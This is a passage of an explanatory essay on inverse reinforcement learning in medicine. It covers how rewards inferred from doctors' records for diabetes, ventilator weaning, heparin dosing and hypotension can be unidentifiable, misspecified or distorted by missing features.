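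| Level with reward 0.98 | Share of events | Log-likelihood without future rewards | Log-likelihood reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 17.8% | −161,000 | −159,878 |
| Medium | 65% | −146,200 | −143,568 |
| Severe | 17.2% | −161,200 | −162,928 |

Rewards calculated from the shares of events alone are within 2% of the published figures and fall in the same order. The shares account for about nine tenths of the gap between medium and normal. Using 0.1 for the two smaller entries in each vector, as the paper prints them, gives −159,900 for normal, −146,500 for medium and −160,000 for severe, so the order doesn't depend on how one reads the misprint.

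The same arithmetic explains why the estimate was at the corner of the grid and why it was nearly certain. To match the recorded shares exactly, the medium reward would have to exceed the normal one by log(0.65/0.178), or about 1.3. The grid allows a difference of at most 0.97 when each level gets at least 0.01, so the estimate is at that limit. Moving 0.01 of reward from medium to normal lowers the log-likelihood by about 39 points, which makes the neighbouring vector about 10¹⁷ times less probable.

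If 65% of the events had been severe instead, this calculation would have assigned the 0.98 to severe HbA1c, and the doctors would have appeared to prefer badly controlled diabetes.

Nobody can reproduce the published figures exactly, because Asoh and colleagues don't report the transition estimates or the discount factor γ, and future rewards depend on both. Shiro and colleagues used γ values of 0.9 and 0.5 in the heart failure study.

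### What the standard formula would learn from

An imaginary clinic with two HbA1c levels and two drugs shows the effect of summing only over the treatments available in the patient's current state, as the standard formula does.

| Chance of a normal HbA1c at the next visit | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient now medium | 20% | 10% |
| Patient now normal | 60% | 50% |

The doctors prefer drug A and give it at 60% of visits, whatever the patient's HbA1c level. Because neither drug works very well, the level is medium at about 73% of visits in the long run. Of 1,500 visits, about 1,100 would be medium and 400 normal, and the doctors would prescribe A 900 times and B 600 times. One candidate reward gives a point for each normal visit, and the other gives a point for each medium visit. To keep the arithmetic short, Q counts rewards from only the current visit and the next.

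Drug A raises the chance of a normal result by 10 percentage points in both states. Its Q is therefore 0.1 higher than B's under the reward for normal, and 0.1 lower under the reward for medium. The points for the current visit are the same for both drugs, so they cancel in the standard formula. Each prescription of A adds 0.1 to the log-likelihood advantage of the normal reward, and each prescription of B subtracts 0.1. The total is (900 − 600) × 0.1 = 30 in favour of normal, which multiplies its odds by about ten trillion. The standard formula can therefore infer the doctors' goal from their prescriptions, even though most of their patients do not reach it.

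With the Tokyo denominator, the same 1,500 visits have a log-likelihood of −2,897 under the reward for normal and −1,947 under the reward for medium, which is 950 higher. The doctors' preference for drug A still counts towards the total, but the frequency of medium visits outweighs it.

The actual prescriptions' contribution to the Tokyo figures can be estimated roughly. If doctors picked at random among the 38 combinations, the standard log-likelihood formula would give −32,198 × log 38, or about −117,100. A reward has to score higher than that to explain any of their choices. The published figures aren't directly comparable because they also include the probability of each patient's HbA1c level. The best possible score for the levels alone is about −28,700, reached when a model's probabilities equal the recorded shares. Subtracting this from the medium reward's published figure of −143,568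 leaves at least −114,900 for the prescriptions. A typical prescription was therefore at least 7% more probable under the medium reward than under random choice.

That is a small amount of real evidence, and Laplace smoothing could have produced it. If no medium patient ever received a combination, smoothing assigns it a 1/3 chance of leading to each level. Most medium patients on a familiar combination probably stayed medium, so the familiar combination looks better under the medium reward and the doctors appear to choose well. Under the normal reward, the untried combination looks very good because of its 1/3 chance of leading to normal, and the doctors appear to choose badly by never using it. Even with the standard denominator, the model might have favoured the medium reward because doctors kept to the combinations they usually prescribed.

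### Different rewards behind the same prescriptions

Even with accurate transitions and the standard formula, there may be no unique reward that explains the records. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) credits Ng and Russell's 2000 paper with the first formal statement of the IRL problem. Ng and Russell already acknowledged that many rewards can explain the same behaviour. The simplest example is a constant reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that if the expert only ever takes optimal actions, a constant reward explains any record, because it makes every action optimal. The exponential choice model avoids this problem because it predicts random choices under a constant reward, a prediction the data can contradict.

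The exponential model has an ambiguity of its own, called potential shaping. Attach any number c(s) to each state, and change the reward to

new R(s, a) = R(s, a) + c(s) − γ × (the average of c over the possible next states).

The change adds a bonus c(s) for the patient's current state s and subtracts the bonus for the state she is in at the next visit. Over a whole course of treatment, all the bonuses cancel except the one for the starting state, which is the same whichever drug the doctor chooses. Every Q in state s therefore rises by c(s), so the choice probabilities don't change. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) notes that the converse also holds: any two rewards that lead to the same choice probabilities differ by a change of this form.

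In the two-drug clinic, with γ = 0.9, all three of these rewards predict exactly the same prescriptions:

| State and drug | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, drug A | 1 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Normal, drug B | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Medium, drug A | 0 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Medium, drug B | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |

Reward 1 describes doctors who want a normal HbA1c. Reward 2 comes from attaching c = 2 to the medium level, which makes the doctors appear to prefer medium patients. Reward 3 describes doctors who like drug A and are indifferent to HbA1c. Under the standard formula, no number of records from this clinic could distinguish between the three rewards. The Tokyo denominator would, but only because it compares values across states, which is also why it favours frequent states.

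The differences between the rewards matter once treatment changes. Suppose a new formulation of drug A brings 90% of medium patients to normal and keeps 90% of normal patients there, while drug B works as before. Under reward 1, the best policy is then drug A for everyone. A program using reward 2 would have agreed perfectly with the doctors before the new formulation, but afterward it would give medium patients drug B, because B usually keeps them medium.

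*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) measures the ambiguity in the reward by counting its free entries. The Tokyo model has three states and 38 treatments, so a reward that can depend on both state and treatment has 3 × 38 = 114 entries. A policy supplies only 3 × 37 = 111 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves three entries free, one per state, and observing the doctors for longer would not determine them.

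Asoh and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by assuming that the reward depends on HbA1c alone. Only reward 1 in the two-drug table meets that condition. The assumption is helpful if doctors care only about HbA1c. If they also avoid certain drugs because of side effects, the model can represent that concern only through the rewards for HbA1c levels, so a doctor who is wary of insulin can appear not to mind high blood sugar.

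### Goals and mistakes

Suppose a patient's HbA1c stays at 7.5% for a year and her doctor never changes the prescription. The records would be the same whether the doctor had decided that 7.5% was safe for her or had meant to add a drug and kept putting it off.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem in general. They describe a person as a pair: a reward, and a planner that turns rewards into decisions, including any biases and errors. For any observed policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. An extreme example ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. Reversing both the reward and the planner also gives the same policy. In the exponential choice model, only the product of β and Q matters, so changing the sign of both leaves every probability the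 same. A doctor who competently pursues normal HbA1c would therefore prescribe the same treatments as one who wants to prevent it but consistently picks the wrong means.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out such accounts, however contrived they seem. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every pair that fits must contain enough information to regenerate the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy. The planner that ignores its reward is hardly more complex than the policy, and neither is a planner that maximises the immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the doctor did and 0 for everything else. A realistic account of what doctors want, know and get wrong takes a longer program, so a preference for short programs makes it less likely to be chosen.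 The argument depends somewhat on the programming language, since the realistic account could be the shortest in a language designed for the purpose, but Armstrong and Mindermann defend it for languages they consider reasonable.

They conclude that IRL needs "normative assumptions" about the person's goals or rationality, which observation cannot supply. Such assumptions are easy to find in medicine. For example, nobody seriously believes that Tokyo's doctors were trying to harm their patients and failing. Asoh and colleagues relied on such an assumption when they found their result counter-intuitive. But outside knowledge helps much less with the patient at 7.5, because both accounts of the doctor are plausible.

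### How wrong the choice model can be

Every method discussed so far fixes one planner in advance, usually a model of a doctor who mostly picks the best option and sometimes errs at random. Skalse and Abate regard such models as certainly wrong about people to some extent, and don't expect anyone to eliminate this problem, except possibly in very narrow domains. They ask how wrong a model can be before the inferred reward becomes wrong too, and derive necessary and sufficient conditions for several standard models. They also review earlier work by Chan and colleagues, who found that a wrong choice model can cause large errors in the reward and that these errors shrink as the model improves, and by Freedman and colleagues, who found that a mistake about which options the person had can be catastrophic in some cases.

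The Tokyo model treats DPP-4 inhibitors as available from January 2000, almost ten years before they went on sale in Japan, so it counts doctors in those years as having chosen not to prescribe them. This may partly explain why the doctors' policy matched the optimal one so poorly, since the optimal policy gives severe patients a DPP-4 inhibitor alone.

The discount factor, γ, also has a large effect on the inferred benefit. Suppose that adding a drug loses one point to side effects now and gains b points at every later visit. With γ = 0.9, the discounted gains add up to 9b, so if a doctor adds the drug, b must be more than 0.11. With γ = 0.5, they add up to b, so the same prescription implies that b is more than 1. The analyst's choice of γ therefore changes the minimum inferred benefit ninefold. Van der Laan and colleagues treat γ as known because estimating it from choices requires further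 assumptions or other sources of information.

Neither value suits diabetes very well. With monthly visits, a discount factor of 0.9 gives a complication ten years away about three millionths of the weight of an immediate one, although preventing such complications is a major reason for treating diabetes. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods go further and tacitly assume that the expert considers only immediate rewards.

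### Assumptions that make the reward unique

Several groups have shown how to recover the reward with more information. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same goal pursued under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test for two experts. Each expert has one unknown number per state, so the three Tokyo levels give six unknowns, and the two sets of transitions must differ enough to determine all but one of them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability* shows that a few well-chosen environments suffice when an experimenter can control them, as a psychologist can redesign a maze for a mouse.

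Researchers could compare doctors' choices before and after a new drug class arrives, or between two hospitals whose patients respond differently to the same drugs. Either comparison would help to separate rewards 1 and 2. Both require that the doctors' goals are the same in both settings, which is doubtful when two hospitals follow different guidelines or when a trial like ACCORD is published between the two periods. More environments would also not settle which choices reflect the doctors' goals and which are mistakes, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, that ambiguity can remain however many environments are observed.

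Another remedy is normalisation, which economists have long used in models of repeated choice. The analyst fixes the reward of one reference action in every state, for instance by setting the reward for not treating to zero, and the other rewards then have a unique solution. In the two-drug clinic, setting drug B's reward to zero selects reward 3, in which doctors appear indifferent to HbA1c. That solution is unique because the analyst chose the reference, so it is not a finding about the doctors.

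Van der Laan and colleagues show that every reward that fits the choices gives the same difference in total reward between two policies, as long as the transitions stay the same. For a patient who starts at the medium level, always prescribing drug A instead of drug B gains 1.41 points under all three rewards in the table. If the choice model and the transition estimates are right, a hospital could therefore use its own doctors' standards to compare policies for its existing drugs, without knowing whether those doctors want a normal HbA1c, want a medium one, or just like drug A. The new formulation of drug A would change the transitions, so the three rewards would no longer give the same difference.

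## Ventilation, sedation and heparin: reward weights fitted to intensive care decisions

The Tokyo researchers inferred one number for each HbA1c level, but intensive care doctors balance several aims at once. Researchers studying intensive care have therefore listed reward terms from clinical guidelines and used IRL to estimate the weight of each. Their main example is weaning, which means taking a patient off a mechanical ventilator. If doctors remove the ventilator too early, they may have to put the breathing tube back in (reintubation), which is distressing and prolongs the stay. If they wait too long, the patient is more likely to get pneumonia, or delirium from prolonged sedation. Clinicians disagree about the best protocol for weaning.

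### A stated reward for weaning

In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation*, Prasad, Cheng and colleagues (2017) trained a policy on MIMIC records of adults who had spent more than 24 hours on a ventilator. The state had 32 variables, updated every ten minutes. Each of the eight actions combined ventilator on or off with one of four sedation levels. The reward drew on guidelines from the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. Before removing the breathing tube, doctors there check three vital signs (breathing rate, heart rate and the acidity of arterial blood) and three oxygenation criteria (blood oxygen saturation, the percentage of oxygen in the supplied air, and PEEP, the pressure the ventilator keeps in the lungs between breaths). Seven constants, C₁ to C₇, weighted the reward's terms.

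The learned policy agreed with the hospital's doctors on ventilation in about 85% of intervals and on sedation in 58%. Patients whose treatment matched the policy exactly were never reintubated, and reintubations generally became more common as disagreement grew. This is weak evidence for the policy, because there is little room for disagreement when a patient recovers smoothly. The policy was also considerably sensitive to the relative weights of the reward terms, and the paper suggests IRL as a more principled way to design the reward.

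### Inferring the weights

Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, took up that suggestion. They kept the seven terms and selected patients from MIMIC in the same way, but used only the 707 admissions in which doctors sedated the patient with propofol, training on 566 and testing on 141. Their state had 13 variables: the six in the guidelines, four other measurements of breathing and circulation, age, weight, and whether the patient was on the ventilator. The eight actions combined ventilator on or off with four propofol levels. Like the 2017 study, theirs excluded patients who were not successfully discharged, so the records contain no weaning decision that ended in death.

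The researchers first tried apprenticeship learning, which adjusts the weights until the learned policy accumulates the same discounted total of each reward feature as the doctors did. It didn't converge. They blamed features that depend on the length of stay and the number of intubations, which vary for reasons unrelated to the quality of treatment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that even when this method works, matching the totals is enough to imitate the expert but not to identify the weights.

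Yu and colleagues then used Bayesian IRL with the standard choice formula rather than the one from the Tokyo work. As in that work, a sampler moved between neighbouring points on a grid, and each move required finding the best policy for a new set of weights.

They used fitted Q-iteration to find that policy without a transition function. The method first sets Q(s, a) to the reward of each recorded step. It then computes a target for every step, equal to the reward plus γ times the highest current Q in the next recorded state. A regression (here an ensemble of small decision trees) is fitted to predict these targets from state and action. Repeating this process carries information about later rewards back to earlier decisions. The estimates settled after about 40 rounds.

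| Weight | Term | Inferred value |
|---|---|---|
| C₁ | Vital signs within their normal range | 0.26 |
| C₂ | Penalty for a change of more than 20% in a vital sign | 0.06 |
| C₃ | Bonus for taking the patient off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| C₄ | Bonus for each further interval off it | 0.12 |
| C₅ | Penalty for each unmet oxygenation criterion while off it | 0.08 |
| C₆ | Each further interval on the ventilator | 0.28 |
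| C₇ | Penalty for putting the patient on it | 0.02 |

The researchers compared these values with equal weights of 1/7, or about 0.14. They concluded that doctors give more weight to keeping vital signs stable and avoiding extra time on the ventilator than to the other factors.

### Reading the weights

The weights are not directly comparable, because the terms they multiply differ in size and frequency. C₁ multiplies a sum over three vital signs that can reach about 4.5 in every interval, while the bonus for removing the ventilator occurs perhaps once in a stay. A measurement's units also affect how much its score can vary. Heart rate scores about 1.5 when it is within range and 0.5 when it is well outside. If pH enters in its own units, with an upper limit of 7.45, the scores for a normal 7.4 and a life-threatening 7.0 differ by only about 0.001. A large C₁ would then tell us almost nothing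 about how much doctors care about pH.

The text describes C₆ as a cost, but the printed formula adds it to the reward. The search could not have corrected the sign because it allowed only weights between 0 and 1. With a minus sign, the ventilator terms favour taking every ventilated patient off the ventilator. Staying on scores −0.28 per interval, while coming off scores at least 0.18 − 3 × 0.08 = −0.06, even if the patient fails all three oxygenation criteria. With a plus sign, the ventilator terms favour keeping every patient on, which scores 0.28, while coming off scores at most 0.18. In either case, only expected changes in vital signs could lead to different decisions for different patients.

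The test results suggest that the program used the plus sign. The authors compared the inferred weights with equal weights and three random sets:

| Weights | Agreement on ventilation | Agreement on sedation | Agreement on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred | 99.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |
| Equal | 99.6% | 53.9% | 53.5% |
| Random 1 | 45.7% | 51.0% | 23.5% |
| Random 2 | 35.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Random 3 | 34.9% | 54.1% | 17.2% |

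All three random sets of weights reward coming off the ventilator more than staying on it, and their policies disagreed with the doctors on ventilation more than half the time. With a plus sign, the inferred and equal weights reward staying on at least as much as coming off. If this is right, the largest inferred weight rewards keeping patients ventilated, which is the opposite of the authors' interpretation.

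Agreement of 99.7% is also less impressive than it sounds. The state includes whether the patient is on the ventilator, so a rule can simply leave the ventilator as it is. The test set has about 1,065 ten-minute intervals per admission. If doctors start and stop ventilation once each in a typical stay, this rule will match them 99.8% of the time without ever recommending weaning.

Equal weights did almost as well as the inferred ones, so the records give little basis for choosing between two quite different sets of priorities. The Tokyo model had the same reward ambiguity. Yu and colleagues also concluded that doctors attend more to heart rate and breathing rate than to oxygenation, because the learned policy relied most on age, heart rate and breathing rate. But the policy with equal weights relied on the same three variables, so this pattern didn't come from the inferred priorities. In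 the 2017 study, whose patients came from the same hospital, oxygen measurements and pH ranked highest.

The authors also split the test set by how weaning had gone. They treated the care of patients who were intubated once and passed their breathing trials as expert, and the care of patients who were intubated several times as non-expert. The inferred policy matched 44.5% of sedation decisions in the expert group and 63.4% in the non-expert group. The authors conclude that the method improves vital signs and reduces reintubations compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, but their results measure only agreement with doctors.

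### When the designer leaves something out

This kind of IRL can only weight the reward terms it is given, however accurate the search. None of the seven terms measures pain, delirium or depth of sedation, although every action includes a propofol dose. If a doctor reduces the dose so that a patient can wake up and talk to her family, the model can account for the decision only through its effects on vital signs and ventilation. A policy that optimises the fitted reward could also earn reward by sedating a patient more deeply if this slowed her breathing into the normal range.

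An example shows how leaving a term out of the reward distorts the weights on the others. Suppose doctors must decide whether to remove the ventilator from each of 200 patients, half of whom have poor oxygenation. Eighty of those 100 are breathing fast, as are 20 of the 100 with good oxygenation. The doctors consider only oxygenation, and keep the ventilator in place for 90% of patients with poor oxygenation and 10% of the others.

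In the exponential choice model with β = 1 and a single decision, the log-odds of keeping the ventilator equal the penalties for removing it minus the cost of continuing. A fit with both features recovers the doctors' priorities, but a fit without oxygenation can use only breathing. Doctors kept the ventilator for 80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.1 = 74 of the 100 fast breathers and 26 of the 100 others, so the weight on fast breathing becomes log(74/26) − log(26/74), or about 2.1.

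| Term | Both features offered | Oxygenation left out |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for removal with poor oxygenation | 4.4 | Not available |
| Penalty for removal with fast breathing | 0 | 2.1 |
| Cost of continuing ventilation | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The fitted reward makes the doctors appear to care about breathing rate, which they ignored. A policy that maximises this reward takes all 20 patients who have poor oxygenation but are not breathing fast off the ventilator, whereas the doctors would have kept 18 of them on it. More sedation would make this problem worse, because propofol slows breathing without treating the lungs.

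In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) try to detect such gaps by estimating β together with the reward. They treat a low β under every candidate reward as a sign that none of them explains the person's behaviour, but acknowledge that a missing feature can still look like slight noise in the person's choices. That would happen here, because the reduced model predicts exactly the right share of decisions in both breathing groups and only makes the doctors look less consistent. If the records include oxygenation, an analyst can find the error by comparing patients who breathe at the same rate.

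Researchers have tried to automate feature selection. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generate candidate features from powers and products of the state variables and select among them, but they tested the method only on control tasks. In *medR* (2026), a language model selects the features for a stated reward. Its sample reward for ventilation includes a target sedation level, which the seven terms lacked, but no direct measure of pain. Neither approach can supply a feature that depends on information missing from the data.

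### A set of acceptable rewards

A designer can look for rewards that lead to policies existing records can test, rather than for the doctors' one true reward. *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation* (Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez, 2019) applies this idea to 6,883 ventilated patients from MIMIC. Its reward has separate penalties for more than 48 hours on the ventilator, reintubation, and abnormal vital signs while off the ventilator. The absolute values of the three penalties' weights add up to 1. A policy's total score is w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + w₃μ₃, where each μ is the discounted total of one penalized feature under that policy, estimated from the records by importance weighting.

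A set of weights is admissible if the best policy for it passes two tests. Its estimated score must be close to the doctors' own score under the same weights, and the lower confidence limit on that estimate must not fall too far below it. *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the later conference version, writes these conditions as

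1/Δc ≤ (doctors' score) / (policy's score) ≤ Δc, and lower limit ≥ (1 − Δe) × (policy's score),

where the designer chooses Δc and Δe, and all scores must be positive. If the designer's own weights fail, an algorithm searches for the nearest ones that pass.

The 2019 ventilation experiment used a loose threshold for the second test, requiring a lower limit of only one tenth of the estimate. The researchers measured the result by effective sample size. They had 3,883 test admissions, each cut to about 20 hourly steps.

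| Penalty in the starting reward | Effective sample before adjustment | Effective sample after adjustment | Adjusted weights (long ventilation, reintubation, abnormal vital signs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long ventilation only | 2.0 | 13.3 | 0.82, 0.13, 0.05 |
| Reintubation only | 24.6 | 32.7 | −0.07, 0.82, 0.08 |
| Abnormal vital signs only | 113.1 | 119.1 | 0.25, −0.06, 0.68 |
| All three equally | 79.9 | 95.6 | 0.16, 0.43, 0.40 |

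The adjustment helped in all four cases, but an effective sample size of 13 patients is still far too small to judge a policy for intensive care. Admissibility also does not guarantee a sensible goal. In the third row, the adjusted weight on reintubation is −0.06, which turns the penalty into a small bonus. The first test compares scores rather than treatments, so a reward that scored all policies equally would pass it regardless of which treatments the policy chose.

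Most admissible weights heavily emphasise abnormal vital signs off the ventilator, which leads to cautious weaning. The authors note that this may reflect a bias among the doctors, since clinicians tend to wean late. If so, the method will tend to exclude the rewards that would correct the habit most quickly. They accept this and expect designers to move away from current practice in small steps, collecting new evidence after each one.

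Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, also work with sets of rewards. They specify how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best possible score, find the rewards compatible with that limit, and keep only those compatible with every demonstrator. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it. They tested the method on grid worlds and language models. Using it in a hospital would require setting such a limit for each doctor in advance.

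### A neural reward for heparin

Lim and Lee (2024), in *OMG-RL*, replaced the list of terms with a neural network trained to score patient states and doses. They studied heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding if the dose is too high. Doctors monitor it with aPTT, a test of how many seconds blood takes to clot. A typical hand-specified reward, such as the one in *Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies* (2024), gives about +1 when aPTT is between 60 and 100 seconds and about −1 otherwise. Lim and Lee objected that doctors consider much more than one test.

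The researchers used hourly records of 1,911 MIMIC patients and six dose levels. They first trained a simulator to predict a patient's condition an hour later. They then ran the current policy on simulated patients and adjusted the reward network to score the doctors' recorded decisions higher and the policy's lower. Finally, they updated the policy to increase its reward under the adjusted network, with a penalty on state-action pairs far from the data, and repeated the cycle.

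A network can represent goals that a weighted list cannot, such as a different target for each kind of patient. Lim and Lee give the example of heparin guidelines that differ between clots in the veins and coronary artery disease. However, none of the 16 variables in their state is a diagnosis, so their network could not learn that distinction directly. The state also omits aPTT. It includes two other clotting measures, PT and INR, but doctors use these mainly to monitor a different drug, warfarin. Two patients with aPTT values of 50 and 120 seconds need opposite dose changes, but the policy cannot distinguish them if their other measurements are the same. The designers still limited what the reward could depend on when they chose the state variables.

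The authors counted treatment as successful if the aPTT reward stayed above 0.8 (an aPTT of about 62 to 98 seconds) for at least two hours. Their policy succeeded in about 60% of simulated 36-hour treatments, about the same as a policy trained in the same simulator on the aPTT reward. The doctors' success rate was lower, but it came from real patients, while the policies' rates came from the simulator, whose errors could favour the policies. Using importance weighting on real test records, the authors found very little difference between the learned policies. They did not measure bleeding or clots.

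During training, the policy's score under the learned reward rose to about 20, but a rising score is not evidence of better treatment. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied rewards learned from people's comparisons of behaviour. They found that optimising a wrongly learned reward took policies outside the reward's training data, where they earned high learned rewards but low true ones. The heparin policy recommended more extreme doses than the doctors in some cases, and the researchers who trained it could not tell from the network whether there was a good reason for them.

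A clinician reading the ventilation weights can object that 0.02 is too little for reintubation, or notice that C₆ has the wrong sign. To find a similar error in a reward network, she would have to compare its scores for many hypothetical patients and doses, guessing which comparisons might expose it. Lim and Lee mainly checked whether the aPTT reward rose along with the learned reward, so they still relied on a stated clinical goal to judge what the network had learned.

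## Low blood pressure in intensive care: what clinicians saw and the record omits

Hypotension, or low blood pressure, can starve the organs of oxygen. Intensive care doctors treat it with intravenous fluids, vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels), or both, and they disagree on how to apply the guidelines. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, inferred the goals behind these treatments from the records of 16,502 MIMIC patients. Like Lim and Lee in their heparin study, they used a neural network for the reward, but gave it a structure that a clinician could read.

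### A reward built from ranges

Their method adapts adversarial IRL, which trains a treatment policy and a classifier against each other:

1. Run the current policy on simulated patients.
2. Train the classifier to tell the policy's steps from the clinicians'. Each step consists of a patient state, a treatment and the next state.
3. Set the reward for a step to log D − log(1 − D), where D is the classifier's score for how likely the step is to be a clinician's. A score of 0.5 gives a reward of zero, and 0.9 gives 2.2.
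4. Update the policy to earn more reward, and return to step 1.

Ideally, training ends when the classifier can no longer distinguish the two. The original algorithm runs policies in the real environment, which is impossible with stored records. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez instead simulated each step by finding recorded patients in a similar state who had received the same treatment, and copying what happened next to one of them. Such matches are scarce for unusual treatments, so the researchers started from a policy cloned from the clinicians.

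The learned reward combines a shaping term, which does not affect which policy is best, with a goal term, which depends only on the patient's state. Intensivists had told the researchers that they judge measurements in ranges, such as acceptable or worrying. The goal term therefore uses five measurements, each classed as low, medium or high: mean blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine (a marker of kidney function) and lactate (which rises when tissues lack oxygen). The program learns the boundaries between classes and a separate reward for each of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A penalty on large rewards left only about 73 combinations with a meaningful value.

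On patients held out from training, the cloned policy matched 73.7% of the clinicians' choices among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose. A policy trained with an unrestricted reward network matched 71.1%, and the one trained with the readable reward matched 64.4%. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how often doctors gave neither treatment. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, studied 15,653 stays from the same database and found that doctors gave neither in 83% of hourly intervals. If the share was close to that among Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's patients, a policy that never treated anyone would have matched the clinicians' choices more often than any of the three.

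### What one intensivist could check

The readable reward was lowest for patients with low blood pressure, little urine and a fast heart rate. The researchers showed it to an intensivist, who agreed that doctors give fluids and vasopressors to raise blood pressure and urine output. The boundary for low urine output matched his own. The boundary for low blood pressure, around 47 mmHg, was lower than he expected, but it could mark a level to avoid, since a doctor might act at 55 to prevent a fall to 47. Some of the middle rewards were counterintuitive to him. In places the model penalised creatinine more than blood pressure, although these treatments barely change creatinine. When the researchers repeated the training, the extreme rewards stayed much the same, but the order of the middle ones varied.

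A check like this can catch an absurd reward, such as one that favours low blood pressure. It is weaker evidence that the reward is complete, because clinicians had helped choose the five measurements and almost any doctor would agree that very low blood pressure is bad. The researchers' example of a goal doctors forget to mention is keeping the vasopressor dose low, because too much can do harm. Their readable reward has no term for dose, so it could not reveal that goal.

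Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez also acknowledge that doctors act on information outside the database. A doctor at the bedside can see that a patient is pale, confused or bleeding.

### A quarter of decisions that look like errors

Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to measure how much such information might be missing. They start with an example in which patients with low blood pressure need treatment A, patients with high blood pressure need treatment B, and doctors always choose correctly. A quarter of the patients have low blood pressure. If the database omits blood pressure, the patients look identical, but 75% received B and 25% received A. Standard IRL would infer that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were errors.

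A policy that maximises this reward gives B to everyone, which is wrong for a quarter of patients. Behaviour cloning reproduces the doctors' proportions exactly but mistreats more patients, 37.5% overall. It gives A to a random quarter of patients, so it mistreats 75% of those with low blood pressure and 25% of the rest.

The alternative is to assume that the doctors were right and ask what they must have known. Benac and colleagues do this by letting the reward differ slightly between hospital stays:

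reward in stay n = shared reward(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) × z(n, k, a).

Here x is the recorded state and a is the treatment. The points μₖ are typical patient conditions, and κ is a weight that equals 1 at such a point and falls towards 0 as a patient's condition becomes less like it. Each stay has its own coefficients z. Suppose one point represents patients with a blood pressure of 55 and high lactate. If a stay has a coefficient of +0.5 for vasopressors at that point, vasopressors are more rewarding for that patient whenever her condition is close to it.

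The program fits the model in two phases. In the first, it holds all coefficients at zero, finds the shared reward that best explains everyone's treatment, and then freezes that reward. In the second, it adjusts the coefficients, with a penalty on their absolute size, to explain the decisions that the shared reward does not. A further penalty keeps the long-run values Q for zero coefficients close to their first-phase estimates. Without this penalty, the program could improve the fit by changing Q while leaving the coefficients at zero.

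The final measure is the sum of the absolute coefficients in a stay, averaged over all stays. It has no natural unit. Its value depends on the model's setting for how strongly doctors are assumed to prefer the better option, so Benac and colleagues hold that setting fixed when they compare results.

### Tests with known and unknown gaps

In the navigation tests, a simulated expert crosses a square and must turn left or right at certain places. The expert knows which turn is correct, but the learner sees only the position. The cancer test simulates a slow-growing brain tumour, with a decision about chemotherapy each month for up to 30 months. The hospital test uses 1,684 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV in which mean blood pressure was 65 mmHg or below at some point. The full state consists of 14 clinical measurements and the time since the start. Each hour, the doctors chose fluids, a vasopressor,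 both or neither.

| Test | What the learner lacks or sees | Match with shared reward | Match after per-stay changes | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Lacks one fact, for one turn | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation | Lacks one fact, for two turns | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation | Lacks two facts, for two turns | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer | Sees all but one tissue measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
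| Cancer | Sees two tissue measurements and time | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer | Sees time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| MIMIC-IV | Sees all recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| MIMIC-IV | Sees time and uninformative features | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| MIMIC-IV | Sees time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The navigation figures cover only the places where the expert had to turn, since the shared reward already explained nearly every other move. The size of the change rose with the number of hidden facts, not the number of turns, and it also grew as the researchers hid more of the tumour measurements. In the hospital data, adding the informative features to time reduced the size of the change by more than half, while adding uninformative ones had little effect. The method can also show where information may be missing. In the time-only cancer test, the shared reward failed around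 months 3, 9 and 22, and the program made its largest changes near those months.

### How much the free coefficients explain

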